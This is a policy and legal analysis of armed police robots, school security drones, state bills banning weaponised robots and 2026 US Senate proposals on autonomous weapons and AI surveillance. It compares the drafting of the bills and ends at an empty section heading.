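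*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the test for police use of any kind of force. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, had gone into a shop for orange juice and hurried out because the queue was too long. Officers found this suspicious, stopped him and broke his foot in a struggle. The Court told judges to ask, without the benefit of hindsight, whether a reasonable officer on the scene would have used the same force. Judges consider how serious the crime is, whether the suspect is an immediate threat, and whether he is resisting or fleeing. They also make allowance for split-second decisions.

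Both cases assume that the officer could be hurt. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, in *Regulating Police Robots*, point out that police policies and training make the same assumption, and that remote force undermines it. An officer may shoot a man who aims a rifle at her. If he aims at a robot, only property is at risk, so the operator has to show that the man also threatened a person, such as a hostage, a passer-by or an officer who could not get away. An operator who is safe can also usually take longer to decide, which makes it harder to rely on the allowance for split-second decisions.

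In Dallas, Johnson had killed five officers and was still shooting at others in the hallway, so he was a threat to people whether or not the robot was in danger. It is harder to say whether police had to kill him at 1:28. He was wounded and cornered, he held no hostages, and the officers might have been able to pull back and wait. But he had already killed one officer from a second-floor window, and he might have moved through the building if they had retreated.

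In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) the Supreme Court told judges to look at the whole encounter, not only the moment of the shooting. The four hours of talks would count in favour of the police, because they had tried to end the siege peacefully, but also against them, because nobody had to make a split-second choice. A court would probably have upheld the killing, since judges seldom second-guess tactics against a man who is still firing. Outsiders cannot judge whether waiting was too dangerous without the records that the authorities withheld.

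Robots can also make killing unnecessary. In September 2016, two months after the Dallas attack, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used one to take a gun from a suspect. That might not have worked on Johnson, who was alert and shooting.

### San Francisco changes its mind

A 2021 California law, Assembly Bill 481, requires police to get their local elected body's approval for a written policy on military-style equipment, including any remotely piloted vehicle or drone. San Francisco's police, who had not set out to acquire armed robots, therefore had to state in writing the uses of their 17 ground robots, five of which were broken.

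Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, proposed adding a sentence to the draft policy that barred robots from using force against any person. The police crossed it out. Their version allowed robots to kill when the risk of death to the public or officers was "imminent and outweighs any other force option". Read literally, this wording makes little sense, because a risk cannot outweigh an option. It also left unclear whether police had to try anything else first. EFF (2022) objected that the draft also let police take robots to any arrest or search under a warrant, and to loosely defined "critical incidents", which might include protests.

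Symon (2022) reported in *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approve Police Robots For Deadly Force Situations* that the board approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022. According to Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022), supervisors had added requirements that police try or consider alternatives first and that only the chief or one of two senior deputies could authorise a killing. The department said that none of its robots carried a lethal weapon, and it planned to attach explosives in an emergency, as Dallas had done. Police chief William Scott called this "a last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots*.

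More than 100 people protested at City Hall the following Monday. There were also doubts about whether the vote had met the state law's transparency requirements, according to *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, a press release from Supervisor Dean Preston, who had voted no. On 6 December the board reversed itself and banned lethal force by robots, but kept a copy of the proposal open for further debate.

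The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023) states that "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option", a rule in force since 22 January 2023. The rule applies only to the ground robots on the department's list, while drones have a separate policy. The robot section does not mention less-lethal force, and a later board could repeal the rule by an ordinary vote.

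The San Francisco police department already owns equipment that it could turn into a weapon. Its bomb squad has two "pan disrupters", steel tubes that fit on a robot and use a shotgun shell to fire water into a suspicious package. In 2022 police in Oakland discussed loading a similar device with live shotgun rounds, but dropped the idea within a week of a public outcry. Because police can arm a bomb-disposal robot with so little work, a ban on buying armed robots would achieve little without a ban on using robots to harm people.

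### Stun guns in the air

The argument that a robot has no life to protect is a weaker reason to restrict less-lethal weapons, because under *Graham*, police may use reasonable force against someone who violently resists arrest, even if he threatens nobody's life. In September 2024, a SWAT robot in Lubbock, Texas, released tear gas at an armed suspect outside a motel and then rolled on top of him to pin him down. San Francisco's ban on deadly force by robots would probably not have prevented this.

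In 2022, the ethics board of Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine board members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project. The members who resigned worried that the drones would stun innocent students or that hackers would misuse them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). Barry Friedman, who co-wrote *Regulating Police Robots*, was among them.

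The resignations worked because Axon cared about its reputation, but the board had no power to stop the project. Isaacs and colleagues wrote that Axon still had not ruled out the idea. Axon had since bought a company whose drones can fire five blasts at 165 decibels, compared with about 140 for a handgun.

### The school drones

Campus Guardian Angel, run by the Austin company Mithril Defense, has now put its drones into a school. Staff summon them with a panic button, and an AI camera can also trigger them if it detects a weapon, according to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026). Pilots in Austin fly them remotely. The company aims to reach a gunman within 15 seconds and distract him with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, or ram him at up to 60 miles an hour.

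Florida chose three school districts in November 2025 and gave the programme $557,000, according to the Florida Department of Education's *Guardian Angel Drone Pilot Program Launches in Three Florida School Districts* (2025). The first school was Deltona High, near Orlando, where 13 boxes hold about 40 drones. The drones cover only a few places, such as the cafeteria and gym, a company employee said in WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*. The system was ready for use by mid-October, according to Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026). Installation at the other two schools was due to finish in the autumn.

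Georgia set aside $550,000 for its pilot and selected five high schools in May, but Forsyth Central dropped out and the others were still deciding whether to take part, according to WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings*. The Forsyth district said it had never approved the pilot (WGTJ's *Forsyth Central has no plans to pilot a new school safety program*). In early August the company said its drones were protecting schools in three states (WBAP's *Austin Company Deploys School Safety Drones In Three States*, 2026). Nearly three weeks later, *3 states are testing out drones* (Martin, 2026) still described schools in Georgia, Florida and Colorado as planning to deploy them. By early December no one had publicly confirmed that any Georgia school had switched its drones on.

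Nobody has used the drones in a real shooting. Florida plans to count violent incidents at the schools, measure response times and ask students, parents and staff whether they feel safer. The state had published no results by early December, although it had already approved another $564,000 before the first full school year began.

These measures probably cannot show whether the drones stop a gunman. Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, reports that Education Week had counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in the United States by 21 May 2026. That is a rate of about 34 a year. With roughly 100,000 public schools in the country, nine average schools would see one shooting about every 330 years. Even if the risk at the pilot schools were ten times the average, they would see one less than once every 30 years. Florida could learn more from unannounced drills with moving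 people, closed doors and several panic buttons pressed at once. It should also record every false alarm and every case in which a pilot picks the wrong person.

Closed doors are a serious problem because the drones cannot pass through them and schools tell teachers to lock their doors in an attack. The drones can break ordinary windows, but not those with protective film. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, worries that a pilot could hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the gunman. Deputy Trevor Autrey, who is stationed at Deltona High, expects the drones to show him where an attacker is and help him get there faster. They could do that without pepper gel or ramming, although distracting the attacker could matter in the minute before Autrey arrives.

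### What police gain

The best reason to give robots to police is that a machine can go down a hallway in place of an officer. Supporters also expect remote operators, who have less cause to panic, to hold their fire when unsure what a suspect is doing. Isaacs and colleagues add that a robot can bring a Taser within range of an armed man, when officers at a safe distance might be able to use only their guns. These benefits are plausible, but no one has measured them for armed robots.

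Most of the measured benefits come from unarmed machines. In Chula Vista, California, police drones reached the most urgent calls in an average of 3.9 minutes, against 6.3 minutes for officers on the ground. In nearly a quarter of cases, operators resolved the call without sending anyone. Once, an operator saw that a man reported to be waving a gun was holding a lighter, and told the officers before they arrived. These figures come from the police department, which has an interest in the programme's success, but better information could plausibly lead to fewer shootings.

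San Francisco police have mostly used their robots for ordinary scouting. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026), officers used small throwable robots seven times in 2025 to find suspects during searches and other high-risk operations, and used the department's other robots only in training. There were no injuries or complaints. Police flew drones far more often, about 1,122 times between January and August, including training flights.

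The department justified lethal robots by pointing to rare disasters. Its assistant chief cited the 2017 massacre in Las Vegas, where a gunman fired on a concert crowd from the 32nd floor of a hotel. That example is weak because the shooting lasted about ten minutes and the gunman was dead when police broke into his room an hour later. The school shooting in Uvalde, where officers waited more than an hour outside a classroom, is a stronger example. But an explosive like the one used in Dallas could have killed the children inside, so police would have needed a robot with a much more precise weapon.

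### What critics fear

EFF argues that police extend tools meant for exceptional cases to ordinary work. Its example is the cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a mobile phone mast to locate phones. The military developed it for foreign battlefields, and American police later used it to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. Lethal robots have not followed that path so far. The Policing Project, a centre Friedman founded at New York University's law school, knew of no lethal use by American police since Dallas. That weakens the prediction of rapid spread, but it also suggests police have seldom needed such robots. The school drones fit EFF's concern better, since they bring an idea from the war in Ukraine into a school cafeteria.

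Distance may also make force easier to use. An operator watching a screen may miss a chance to calm someone down that an officer in the room would notice. If several people watch the feed, each may feel less responsible. Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that the group might instead restrain a hasty colleague, and they call for more research. The effect may also depend on the weapon. Few officers would casually approve a bomb, but remote-controlled pepper spray could become an easy way to deal with someone who is merely uncooperative.

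Armed police robots, like military ones, can lose their signal or be hacked, which is reason for caution even if operators behave well. These risks were small in Dallas, where police attached a single explosive charge to a robot for one operation, but they would be greater for drones kept loaded in a school all year.

For these reasons, the Policing Project proposes a moratorium on both lethal and less-lethal force by robots, which could last until a task force has studied the risks and the public's views. EFF wants a permanent ban that covers drones and ground robots. The Policing Project would also forbid police robots to block a person's way, except in rescues or to keep people away from a hazard, so a department could not use unarmed robots to close a street to protesters. The group argues that even supporters of armed robots should want rules, because one badly handled incident could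 turn the public against search-and-rescue robots too.

If a moratorium had been in force in Dallas, Brown would have had to keep waiting, with officers still under fire, or send some of them down the hallway.

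## State and city bills against armed robots

San Francisco's ban on deadly force covers one police department's ground robots, while a state law could cover every department in the state, along with companies and hobbyists. Some states already restrict armed drones: in 2014 Wisconsin made it a felony to operate one, and Minnesota has barred police from arming theirs since 2020. But those laws apply to aircraft, so they don't cover a robot dog with a shotgun. Most attempts to write a broader law have failed or stalled.

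### Where the bills stand

Massachusetts has come closest to a general ban. On 20 May 2026 the Massachusetts House of Representatives voted 155 to 1 to pass H.5444, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), which would make it a crime to build, sell, own or operate an armed robot. Lawmakers had filed similar bills in every session since 2017, according to Young's *Mass. House approves `weaponized' drone bill*. H.5444 reached the Senate's Ways and Means Committee the next day, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *MA H5444* (2026), lists no later action. A companion bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), has been in the same committee since September 2025.

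The formal session ended on 31 July, and by early December there was no public sign of a Senate vote. The Senate could still act on H.5444 in an informal session before the new legislature meets in January 2027, but a single objection can stop a bill in an informal session. The bill would also need a final vote in the House, where John Gaskey, a Republican, opposed it.

New York has two bills. One, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), or S3133, resembles the Massachusetts bill. It applies to any person "whether or not acting under color of law", including police officers on duty, though Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* presents it as a ban for civilians. The bill went to the Senate's consumer protection committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50.

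The other bill, S3049 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the executive law*, 2025), covers only police. Senators Jabari Brisport and Julia Salazar introduced an earlier version, S6418, in April 2021, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2022), a group that campaigns to limit federal power. Open States' *Prohibits the use of robots by police agencies* (2025) records no vote on the current version. Both New York bills will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes them in the next few weeks.

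In February 2021, New York City police took an unarmed Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, to a crime scene in the Bronx. Council member Ben Kallos watched the footage "in horror", according to Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill that would* (2021). In March, he and Vanessa Gibson introduced Int. 2240, a fifteen-line bill against armed police robots. In *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021), Human Rights Watch recommended the bill as a model for other governments. There is no public sign that the council adopted it, and the council's unfinished bills lapsed at the end of 2021.

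The Montana Legislature's bill HB 594, the *Killer Robot Attack Ban Act* (2023), lasted less than a month. A House committee set it aside on 27 February 2023, and it missed a deadline two weeks later, according to LegiScan's *MT HB594* (2023).

North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015. Rick Becker, a Republican state representative, had proposed to forbid all weapons, but legislators accepted a police lobbyist's amendment that limited the ban to lethal ones, so police could still fly a drone with a Taser or tear gas. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025) extends the law to robots, and the two chambers passed it 91–0 and 46–0. The line for the governor's signature is blank in the published text, but the bill has probably become law, since governors seldom veto a bill that nobody voted against.

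### Five drafting choices

| Text | What counts as a robot | Weapons covered | Whom it binds | What is exempt | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts H.5444 | A device that moves or flies at a distance from its operator | Anything designed to threaten, injure, incapacitate or kill a person | Everyone, including police | The Pentagon, the state's National Guard and defence contractors; police bomb disposal and some destruction of property; uses with a waiver | At least 18 months in prison; lawsuits |
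| New York S3133 | A similar device on the ground, or an uncrewed aircraft | As in Massachusetts, with stun guns and flamethrowers named | Everyone, including police | Defence contractors; tests of technology against weaponised robots; official bomb disposal and some destruction of property | $25,000 to $100,000; lawsuits |
| New York S3049 | Any object or system that senses, processes and acts | Anything designed to injure, even non-lethally | Police agencies | Nothing | None stated |
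| New York City Int. 2240 | As in S3049 | Anything designed to kill or seriously injure | New York City police | Nothing | None stated |
| Montana HB 594 | A weapon system that attacks targets without further human action | Anything able to injure, kill or destroy property | Individuals and businesses | Nothing | Up to 20 years in prison, $50,000, or both |
| North Dakota HB 1613 | A machine that works at least partly by itself; drones have a separate definition | Lethal and less-lethal weapons, under different rules | Law enforcement agencies | Dangerous objects; lethal force by ground robots against an imminent threat to life | None stated |

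Which machines a ban covers depends on how it defines a robot. S3133 covers ground robots and aircraft but not armed boats, which the Massachusetts wording would include. The definition in S3049 and the city bill is broad enough to include a fixed gun turret and perhaps the software that aims it. That breadth is a problem in S3049, which also forbids police to use robots for surveillance, defined as "any observation or monitoring of civilians". Taken literally, the bill would stop police from sending a drone to look for a lost child.

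North Dakota's definition of a robot is too narrow because it covers only machines that operate "in whole or in part autonomously". A robot dog that keeps its own balance would probably count, but the machine that killed Micah Johnson in Dallas moved only when an officer steered it. The state's limits on lethal robots therefore might not apply to the only kind of robot that American police are known to have used to kill someone.

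Which weapons a bill covers matters most for policing, because police are more likely to put pepper spray or a Taser on a robot than a rifle. The city bill covers only devices designed to cause death or serious injury, so it would allow pepper spray and Tasers. Massachusetts and the two state bills in New York cover less-lethal weapons. But they define a weapon by what it was designed to do, so a company that markets a flamethrower for clearing brush could claim that it was not designed to hurt people. S3133 lists flamethrowers by name, which weakens that claim.

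Montana's bill would have banned only autonomous weapons, because its sponsor was worried about machines that pick people out by their faces, their body heat or a flag on their uniforms, Missoula Current reported. Police could still have used a remotely operated robot to shoot someone. Although the bill called the banned weapons "lethal," it covered any instrument able to cause injury or damage property. It would have applied to a landmine and to the shotgun trap in *Katko v. Briney*.

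The Massachusetts bill and S3133 apply to both police and civilians, including companies. They also forbid anyone, including police, to restrain a person with a robot, armed or not. That would rule out what happened in Lubbock, where a SWAT robot rolled on top of a suspect. Montana's bill named individuals and business entities, so a police officer could have broken it, but it is unclear whether a police department could.

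Exemptions can undo a ban. According to Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026), Massachusetts police could still use armed robots against imminent threats. The bill itself is narrower and allows this only "for the destruction of property" when someone faces death or serious injury. But a charge that destroys a wall can also kill the person behind it. Wood describes a case in Dixmont, Maine, where a man in a mental health crisis fired at an armoured police vehicle from his window. Police sent in a robot with explosives, and the blast brought down his house, though he survived. Under the Massachusetts bill, they could have argued that they were only destroying property. A better exemption would require police to have good reason to think that nobody was within range of the blast.

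The Massachusetts bill also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Its exemption for training refers to "clauses (ii) and (iii)", but clause (iii) is the training exemption itself. The drafters probably meant (i) and (ii). Under the current wording, officers could use an armed robot to dispose of a real bomb but might commit a crime by practising for it.

Proposed penalties have changed most in Massachusetts. The 2023 version set fines of $5,000 to $25,000, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts, which helped develop it. H.5444 sets a minimum of 18 months in prison, without probation or parole, and up to 15 years for repeat offenders. That may deter someone who wants to sell gun-carrying robots, but it is harsh for a teenager who attaches a can of pepper spray to a toy drone, and judges could not give a shorter sentence. S3133's minimum fine of $25,000 would hurt the teenager too, although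 a large company could easily afford the maximum of $100,000.

S3049, the city bill and North Dakota's law set no penalty. If a police department ignored one of them, a resident would have to find grounds to sue and persuade a judge to order the department to stop. The Massachusetts bill and S3133 would make this easier by giving people who are harmed an express right to sue and recover their lawyers' fees.

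### Four robots under the six texts

The table shows how each text would apply to four hypothetical cases, leaving other laws aside. In the first, a police officer uses a remote control to pepper-spray a suspect from a robot dog. In the second, a security guard fires a stun gun from a company drone. In the third, a bomb squad's robot blasts open a door to reach a gunman who is threatening hostages. In the fourth, a defence contractor tests a robot with a remotely fired rifle, under a Pentagon contract.

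| Text | Police dog with pepper spray | Company drone with stun gun | Bomb squad at a door | Contractor's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Illegal | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| New York S3133 | Illegal | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| New York S3049 | Illegal | Not covered | Probably illegal | Not covered |
| New York City Int. 2240 | Probably legal | Not covered | Legal unless likely to kill or seriously injure | Not covered |
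| Montana HB 594 | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| North Dakota HB 1613 | Legal, if the department has a policy on robot force | Not covered | Probably legal | Not covered |

Under Montana's bill, the outcome depends on whether a person or the machine fires. If the robot dog sprayed people by itself, or the contractor's rifle chose its own targets, the people responsible could go to prison for 20 years. North Dakota also forbids police from letting software trigger a weapon, but it does not restrict the contractor or the security company.

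S3049 could prevent a bomb squad from using a robot to blow open a door during a hostage rescue. The bill forbids police to use any robot in a way that "can potentially cause injury", with no exception for emergencies, and the blast could injure a hostage behind the door. The Massachusetts bill and S3133 would allow the blast because lives are at risk. But if a court counted the explosive charge as a weapon, both bills might forbid the squad to blow open a drug dealer's door just to stop him from flushing evidence.

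S3133 exempts only work within the scope of a Pentagon contract, so a start-up that built an armed prototype to win its first contract would break the law. The Massachusetts bill, H.5444, lets the attorney general grant such a company a waiver only if it counts as a "defense industrial company", a term the bill does not define.

Campus Guardian Angel's school drones would be illegal under both the Massachusetts bill and S3133, because both treat chemical irritants as weapons and neither exempts school security. The Massachusetts bill allows waivers for "educational or entertainment purposes", but drones that spray a gunman in a school are used for security.

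### What EFF wants

EFF has campaigned against armed police robots since 2021. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, Guariglia (2026) wrote for the group that legislators had "precious little time". EFF demands that cities buy no armed drones or robots and that rules stop multi-purpose machines from causing harm.

The Massachusetts bill comes closest to banning purchases because it restricts possession as well as use, although police could still own armed robots for bomb disposal and the other exempt purposes. S3133 forbids selling or transferring armed robots but does not mention possession. S3049, the city bill and North Dakota's law restrict only use, so a police department could still buy and store a rifle-carrying robot.

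S3049 goes furthest in restricting multi-purpose machines such as the Dallas robot, because it bans uses that could cause injury, whether or not the robot is armed. The city bill has a similar clause for death and serious injury. Under the Massachusetts bill and S3133, strapping explosives to a robot would count as arming it, but police who flew an unarmed drone into a man's face at 60 miles an hour might not violate either one. North Dakota lets police arm a ground robot in some circumstances, so it meets neither demand.

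None of the six texts meets both demands. A bill could meet them by combining the Massachusetts limits on possession with the city bill's clause on harm from unarmed robots, and extending that clause to less serious injuries. It would also need S3133's exception for bomb disposal, or police would lose their least controversial use of robots.

Privacy groups also want limits on robot surveillance. Albert Fox Cahn, who directed the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told Popular Science that S3133 was an "important step" but that more had to be done about such surveillance. S3133 and the Massachusetts bill require a warrant whenever a human officer would need one for the same search or tracking, although the final Massachusetts text applies this only to armed robots. That limit is odd because most police surveillance drones are unarmed.

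### Objections and replies

Police have objected most strongly to losing the cameras that robots carry. The first draft of North Dakota's 2025 bill would have barred police from using robots in hostage negotiations or to gather evidence without a warrant. Sergeant Dustin Miller, who commands the Bismarck police drone team, told legislators that a warrant often takes two or three hours, according to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025). Sergeant Casey Yunck of Stutsman County wrote that police can replace a damaged drone but not a dead officer. Both were right about that draft, and legislators dropped those restrictions. The same objection applies to S3049. It is much weaker against the Massachusetts bill and S3133, which allow unarmed robots and keep the usual emergency exceptions to the warrant requirement.

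A harder objection to answer is that a robot should be allowed to kill when an officer in its place lawfully could. North Dakota accepted this for ground robots, provided that a human controls the weapon and that someone faces an imminent and substantial risk of death or serious injury. A threat to the robot alone is not enough. The rule keeps the main legal limit on deadly force, but it is weaker than the sponsor's proposed amendment, which required that police have no reasonable alternative and report any use of deadly force by a robot to the attorney general within 24 hours. Under the final version, departments need only write their own policy and document each deployment of a lethally armed robot. Restoring the sponsor's two conditions would have burdened police little, since such cases are very rare.

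In California, similar arguments led Governor Gavin Newsom to veto Assembly Bill 2681, a bill on armed robots that both chambers of the legislature had passed unanimously in 2024. According to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), Newsom thought the bill too restrictive because it would have limited helpful police uses of robots and stopped police from using robotic force in some situations. Even if the Massachusetts bill gets through the Senate, unanimous votes in the legislature would not guarantee that it becomes law.

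The robotics industry is divided. In Gizmodo's *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots*, Throwflame, which sells a robot dog with a flamethrower, said that only "a good robot with a weapon" could stop a bad one. This is unconvincing, since a person attacked by an armed drone would do better to get indoors than to launch another. Boston Dynamics supports the Massachusetts bill and S3133. The trade group AUVSI also backs the Massachusetts bill, and both testified for its Senate version in July 2025, according to The Robot Report. Boston Dynamics has an interest in a ban, because it had already pledged not to arm its robots and a ban would hold its competitors to the same promise, but its concern about public trust may still be valid.

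Hobbyists worry that a ban would unintentionally cover combat robotics, a sport in which contestants use robots with hammers, spinning blades or flamethrowers to disable each other's machines in an arena. A competitor who commented on S3133 pointed out that more than 1,500 robots had taken part in a Connecticut league since 2018, and that owners transported many of them through New York. The bill probably does not apply to these robots, because their weapons are designed to wreck other robots, although they can injure people. But few hobbyists would want to take the risk when the fine is at least $25,000. Massachusetts offers waivers for entertainment, which would solve the problem if a whole competition could apply at once. A one-line exemption for supervised contests would be simpler.

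### Why a state cannot bind federal forces

Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and the Supreme Court has long held that a state may not control how the federal government does its work unless Congress allows it. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court overturned the conviction of a Post Office driver who had no Maryland driving licence. Under the same rule, a state cannot decide which robots the Army brings. The Massachusetts exemption for the Pentagon therefore changes little, and S3133 and the Montana bill would not have bound the Army even though they contain no such exemption.

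The same principle protects other federal agencies, including the immigration agency, while their officers act within their lawful authority. California tried to hold a federal marshal for murder after he shot a man while guarding a Supreme Court justice, but the Court ordered his release in *In re Neagle* (1890) because he had done what his federal duty required. A state could still prosecute a federal officer who used a robot to kill someone without any lawful reason, but it could not keep the robot off the street beforehand.

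Defence contractors have less protection from state law than soldiers do, since many ordinary state laws apply to them. But in 1956 the Supreme Court ruled that Arkansas could not require a state licence from a company building an Air Force base, because the state would in effect be second-guessing the federal government's choice of contractor. A state ban on making a weapon the Pentagon had ordered would probably fail for a similar reason. Exempting contractors avoids a lawsuit the state would probably lose.

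A state may restrict the National Guard's weapons when its governor commands the Guard. S3133 has no general exemption for the Guard, but the Massachusetts bill would exempt it completely. A Massachusetts governor could then send armed robots to a protest with Guard troops, even though the bill would bar the Boston police from doing so. If legislators want the exemption for training and wartime service, they could limit it to those purposes.

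States also control what their own police do for the federal government. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the federal government cannot order local officers to carry out a federal programme. A state could therefore forbid its police from borrowing armed robots from the Army, accepting them as surplus or operating them alongside federal agents. It could not stop the Army from lending them to the immigration agency, so any rule on such loans has to come from Congress.

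## Congress and the 2027 defence bill

In 2026 several senators tried to write limits on military AI into federal law, mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, while most stand-alone bills never leave committee. The senators wanted to restrict how the Pentagon uses autonomous weapons anywhere in the world and how it uses AI to watch Americans. Their two most detailed bills are only partly domestic bans, because neither has a clause that bars armed autonomous weapons from American territory.

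The sponsors of all five bills were Democrats. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the first, S. 4113. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced S. 4656 on 2 June, and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, on 4 June. On 5 June, President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. On 8 June, Adam Schiff of California introduced S. 4697, and Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced another bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the NDAA on 10 June.

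### Rules on autonomous weapons

Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, comes closest to a ban. Under it, the Pentagon could not "develop, procure, field, or employ" an autonomous weapon system, which the bill defines almost exactly as Directive 3000.09 does. It exempts human-supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or aircraft against sudden attacks. These may select only "materiel targets", such as missiles, drones and military vehicles, not individuals, although the vehicles may have people inside. The bill also exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

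Gillibrand's bill would keep semi-autonomous weapons legal only if they have no autonomous mode. It would ban a robot dog with a rifle if its software had a setting that let it pick its own targets, even if nobody ever used the setting. Without that setting, the robot would be legal whether a soldier aimed the rifle or approved each target.

Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, allows autonomous weapons but regulates their design. Every system must keep to a set time, area and group of targets, and record how it chose its targets. For each engagement, the Pentagon must name a "designated commander" who is legally accountable and exercises "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. This directly answers Robert Sparrow's worry that nobody can fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistake, because the commander would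 know beforehand that they were responsible.

But the designated commander is the highest-ranking commissioned officer with authority over the weapon. In a large operation, that could be a general who never sees the video feed. The president is a civilian and so cannot be the designated commander. If the White House gave an illegal order, the officer who carried it out would be blamed under the rule.

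One of Schiff's rules is an outright ban on uncrewed weapons selecting and attacking targets after they lose communications, unless an authorised operator had already selected those targets. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, and Schiff would extend it to autonomous ones. But the wording also mentions "general classes" of targets, so the Pentagon might argue that the rule was satisfied if an operator had selected a class, such as men with rifles, before the link failed.

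Senator Slotkin's bill would ban the launch of nuclear weapons by AI, domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous lethal weapons "without human involvement", according to *AI Guardrails Act*, a summary from her office. The second and third bans closely match the limits in Anthropic's contract. But the Pentagon's spokesman used almost the same phrase for weapons he said the department did not want. According to the summary, humans should set the "left and right parameters" of lethal force, which an officer arguably does by choosing an area and a time limit.

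A bill from July takes another approach. According to *美国国会希望限制人工智能在使用致命武器决策中的作用* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's brief Chinese-language summary of an Axios report, commanders would for the first five years have to confirm each AI-proposed target with information they had obtained without AI. Missile defence would be exempt. If the summary is accurate, this is a tougher test of human judgment than a click on a screen, because the commander would need separate evidence. The test would also become harder to meet as AI processed more of the military's intelligence.

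### Rules on watching Americans

Gillibrand's bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI to track US persons inside the country, map their contacts, give them risk scores or put them on watchlists. The Pentagon also could not use AI to select them for law enforcement attention unless federal law expressly authorised it and officials had a documented reason. If the Pentagon used AI to compile a list of 10,000 protest organisers from phone records, it would break several of these rules.

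The proposed ban's weak point is its exception for protecting troops and bases against a "specific, credible, and articulable threat". Had it applied in Los Angeles in 2025, a commander could have used AI to study protesters by arguing that they threatened his soldiers, although he would have needed to name a specific threat.

The bill also has a drafting mistake in its free-speech clause. The clause bars the Pentagon from using AI "solely on the basis of activity protected by the First Amendment", but omits what it may not use AI to do. The drafters presumably meant to forbid profiling or targeting people for such activity.

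Schiff's surveillance rules are broader, protecting everyone in the United States, not only citizens and permanent residents. They generally require a court order before the Pentagon uses AI to track someone's location, and they forbid using AI to infer a person's religion, race, immigration status or politics. If the Pentagon passes AI products or the underlying systems to another federal agency, that agency must follow the same restrictions, so the immigration agency, for example, could not avoid them by asking the Army to do its analysis.

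Schiff's list of exceptions may undo much of this. It exempts "unarmed platforms" and autonomous systems that are not weapons from the surveillance rules as well as the weapons rules. Read literally, the list would let the Pentagon fly an unarmed drone that used AI to follow a protest leader home. This is probably another mistake, as Schiff's drafters seem to have copied the exclusion from Directive 3000.09, which deals only with weapons, and applied it to privacy rules. A court might read the exception narrowly, but deleting the reference to the surveillance section would be safer.

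### Waivers

Directive 3000.09 includes a waiver for urgent military need. Neither Gillibrand's bill nor Schiff's has a similar waiver, and the summary of Slotkin's bill doesn't mention one.

Gillibrand would let Congress make exceptions instead. If the defense secretary wanted a prohibited weapon, he would have to explain why a semi-autonomous one could not do the job, and Congress would have to pass a resolution approving the weapon and its mission by name. Approval would last three years. The Armed Services Committees would have 20 days to consider the resolution, and Senate debate would be limited to ten hours, so opponents could not block it with a filibuster.

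Under that procedure, a president whose party held both chambers could win approval for an autonomous weapon with bare majorities. But hundreds of elected politicians would have to vote on it in public, whereas three officials can now approve one in private.

Under Schiff's bill, the Pentagon would have to stop using any existing weapon that failed a review and send Congress a plan to fix it. But another section would require regular reports on the justification for "the continued fielding" of weapons that do not comply. A defense secretary could cite that section as evidence that Congress expected some of them to stay in service.

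| Proposal | Autonomous weapons | AI surveillance at home | Waivers | Specific ban on US territory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, S. 4113 (as her office summarises it) | Prohibits lethal ones "without human involvement" | Prohibits mass surveillance | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | Prohibits them, except some defences against equipment | Prohibits tracking, scoring and listing US persons, with exceptions | Only by a vote of Congress | No |
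| Schiff, S. 4697 | Allows them under design rules, with a named commander | Prohibits tracking without a court order, but exempts unarmed platforms | None, though it seems to expect some non-compliance | No |
| Senate committee's NDAA | Allows them with human judgment and a means of intervention | Less specific than the other senators' bills | None reported | None reported |

### What the bills would change at home

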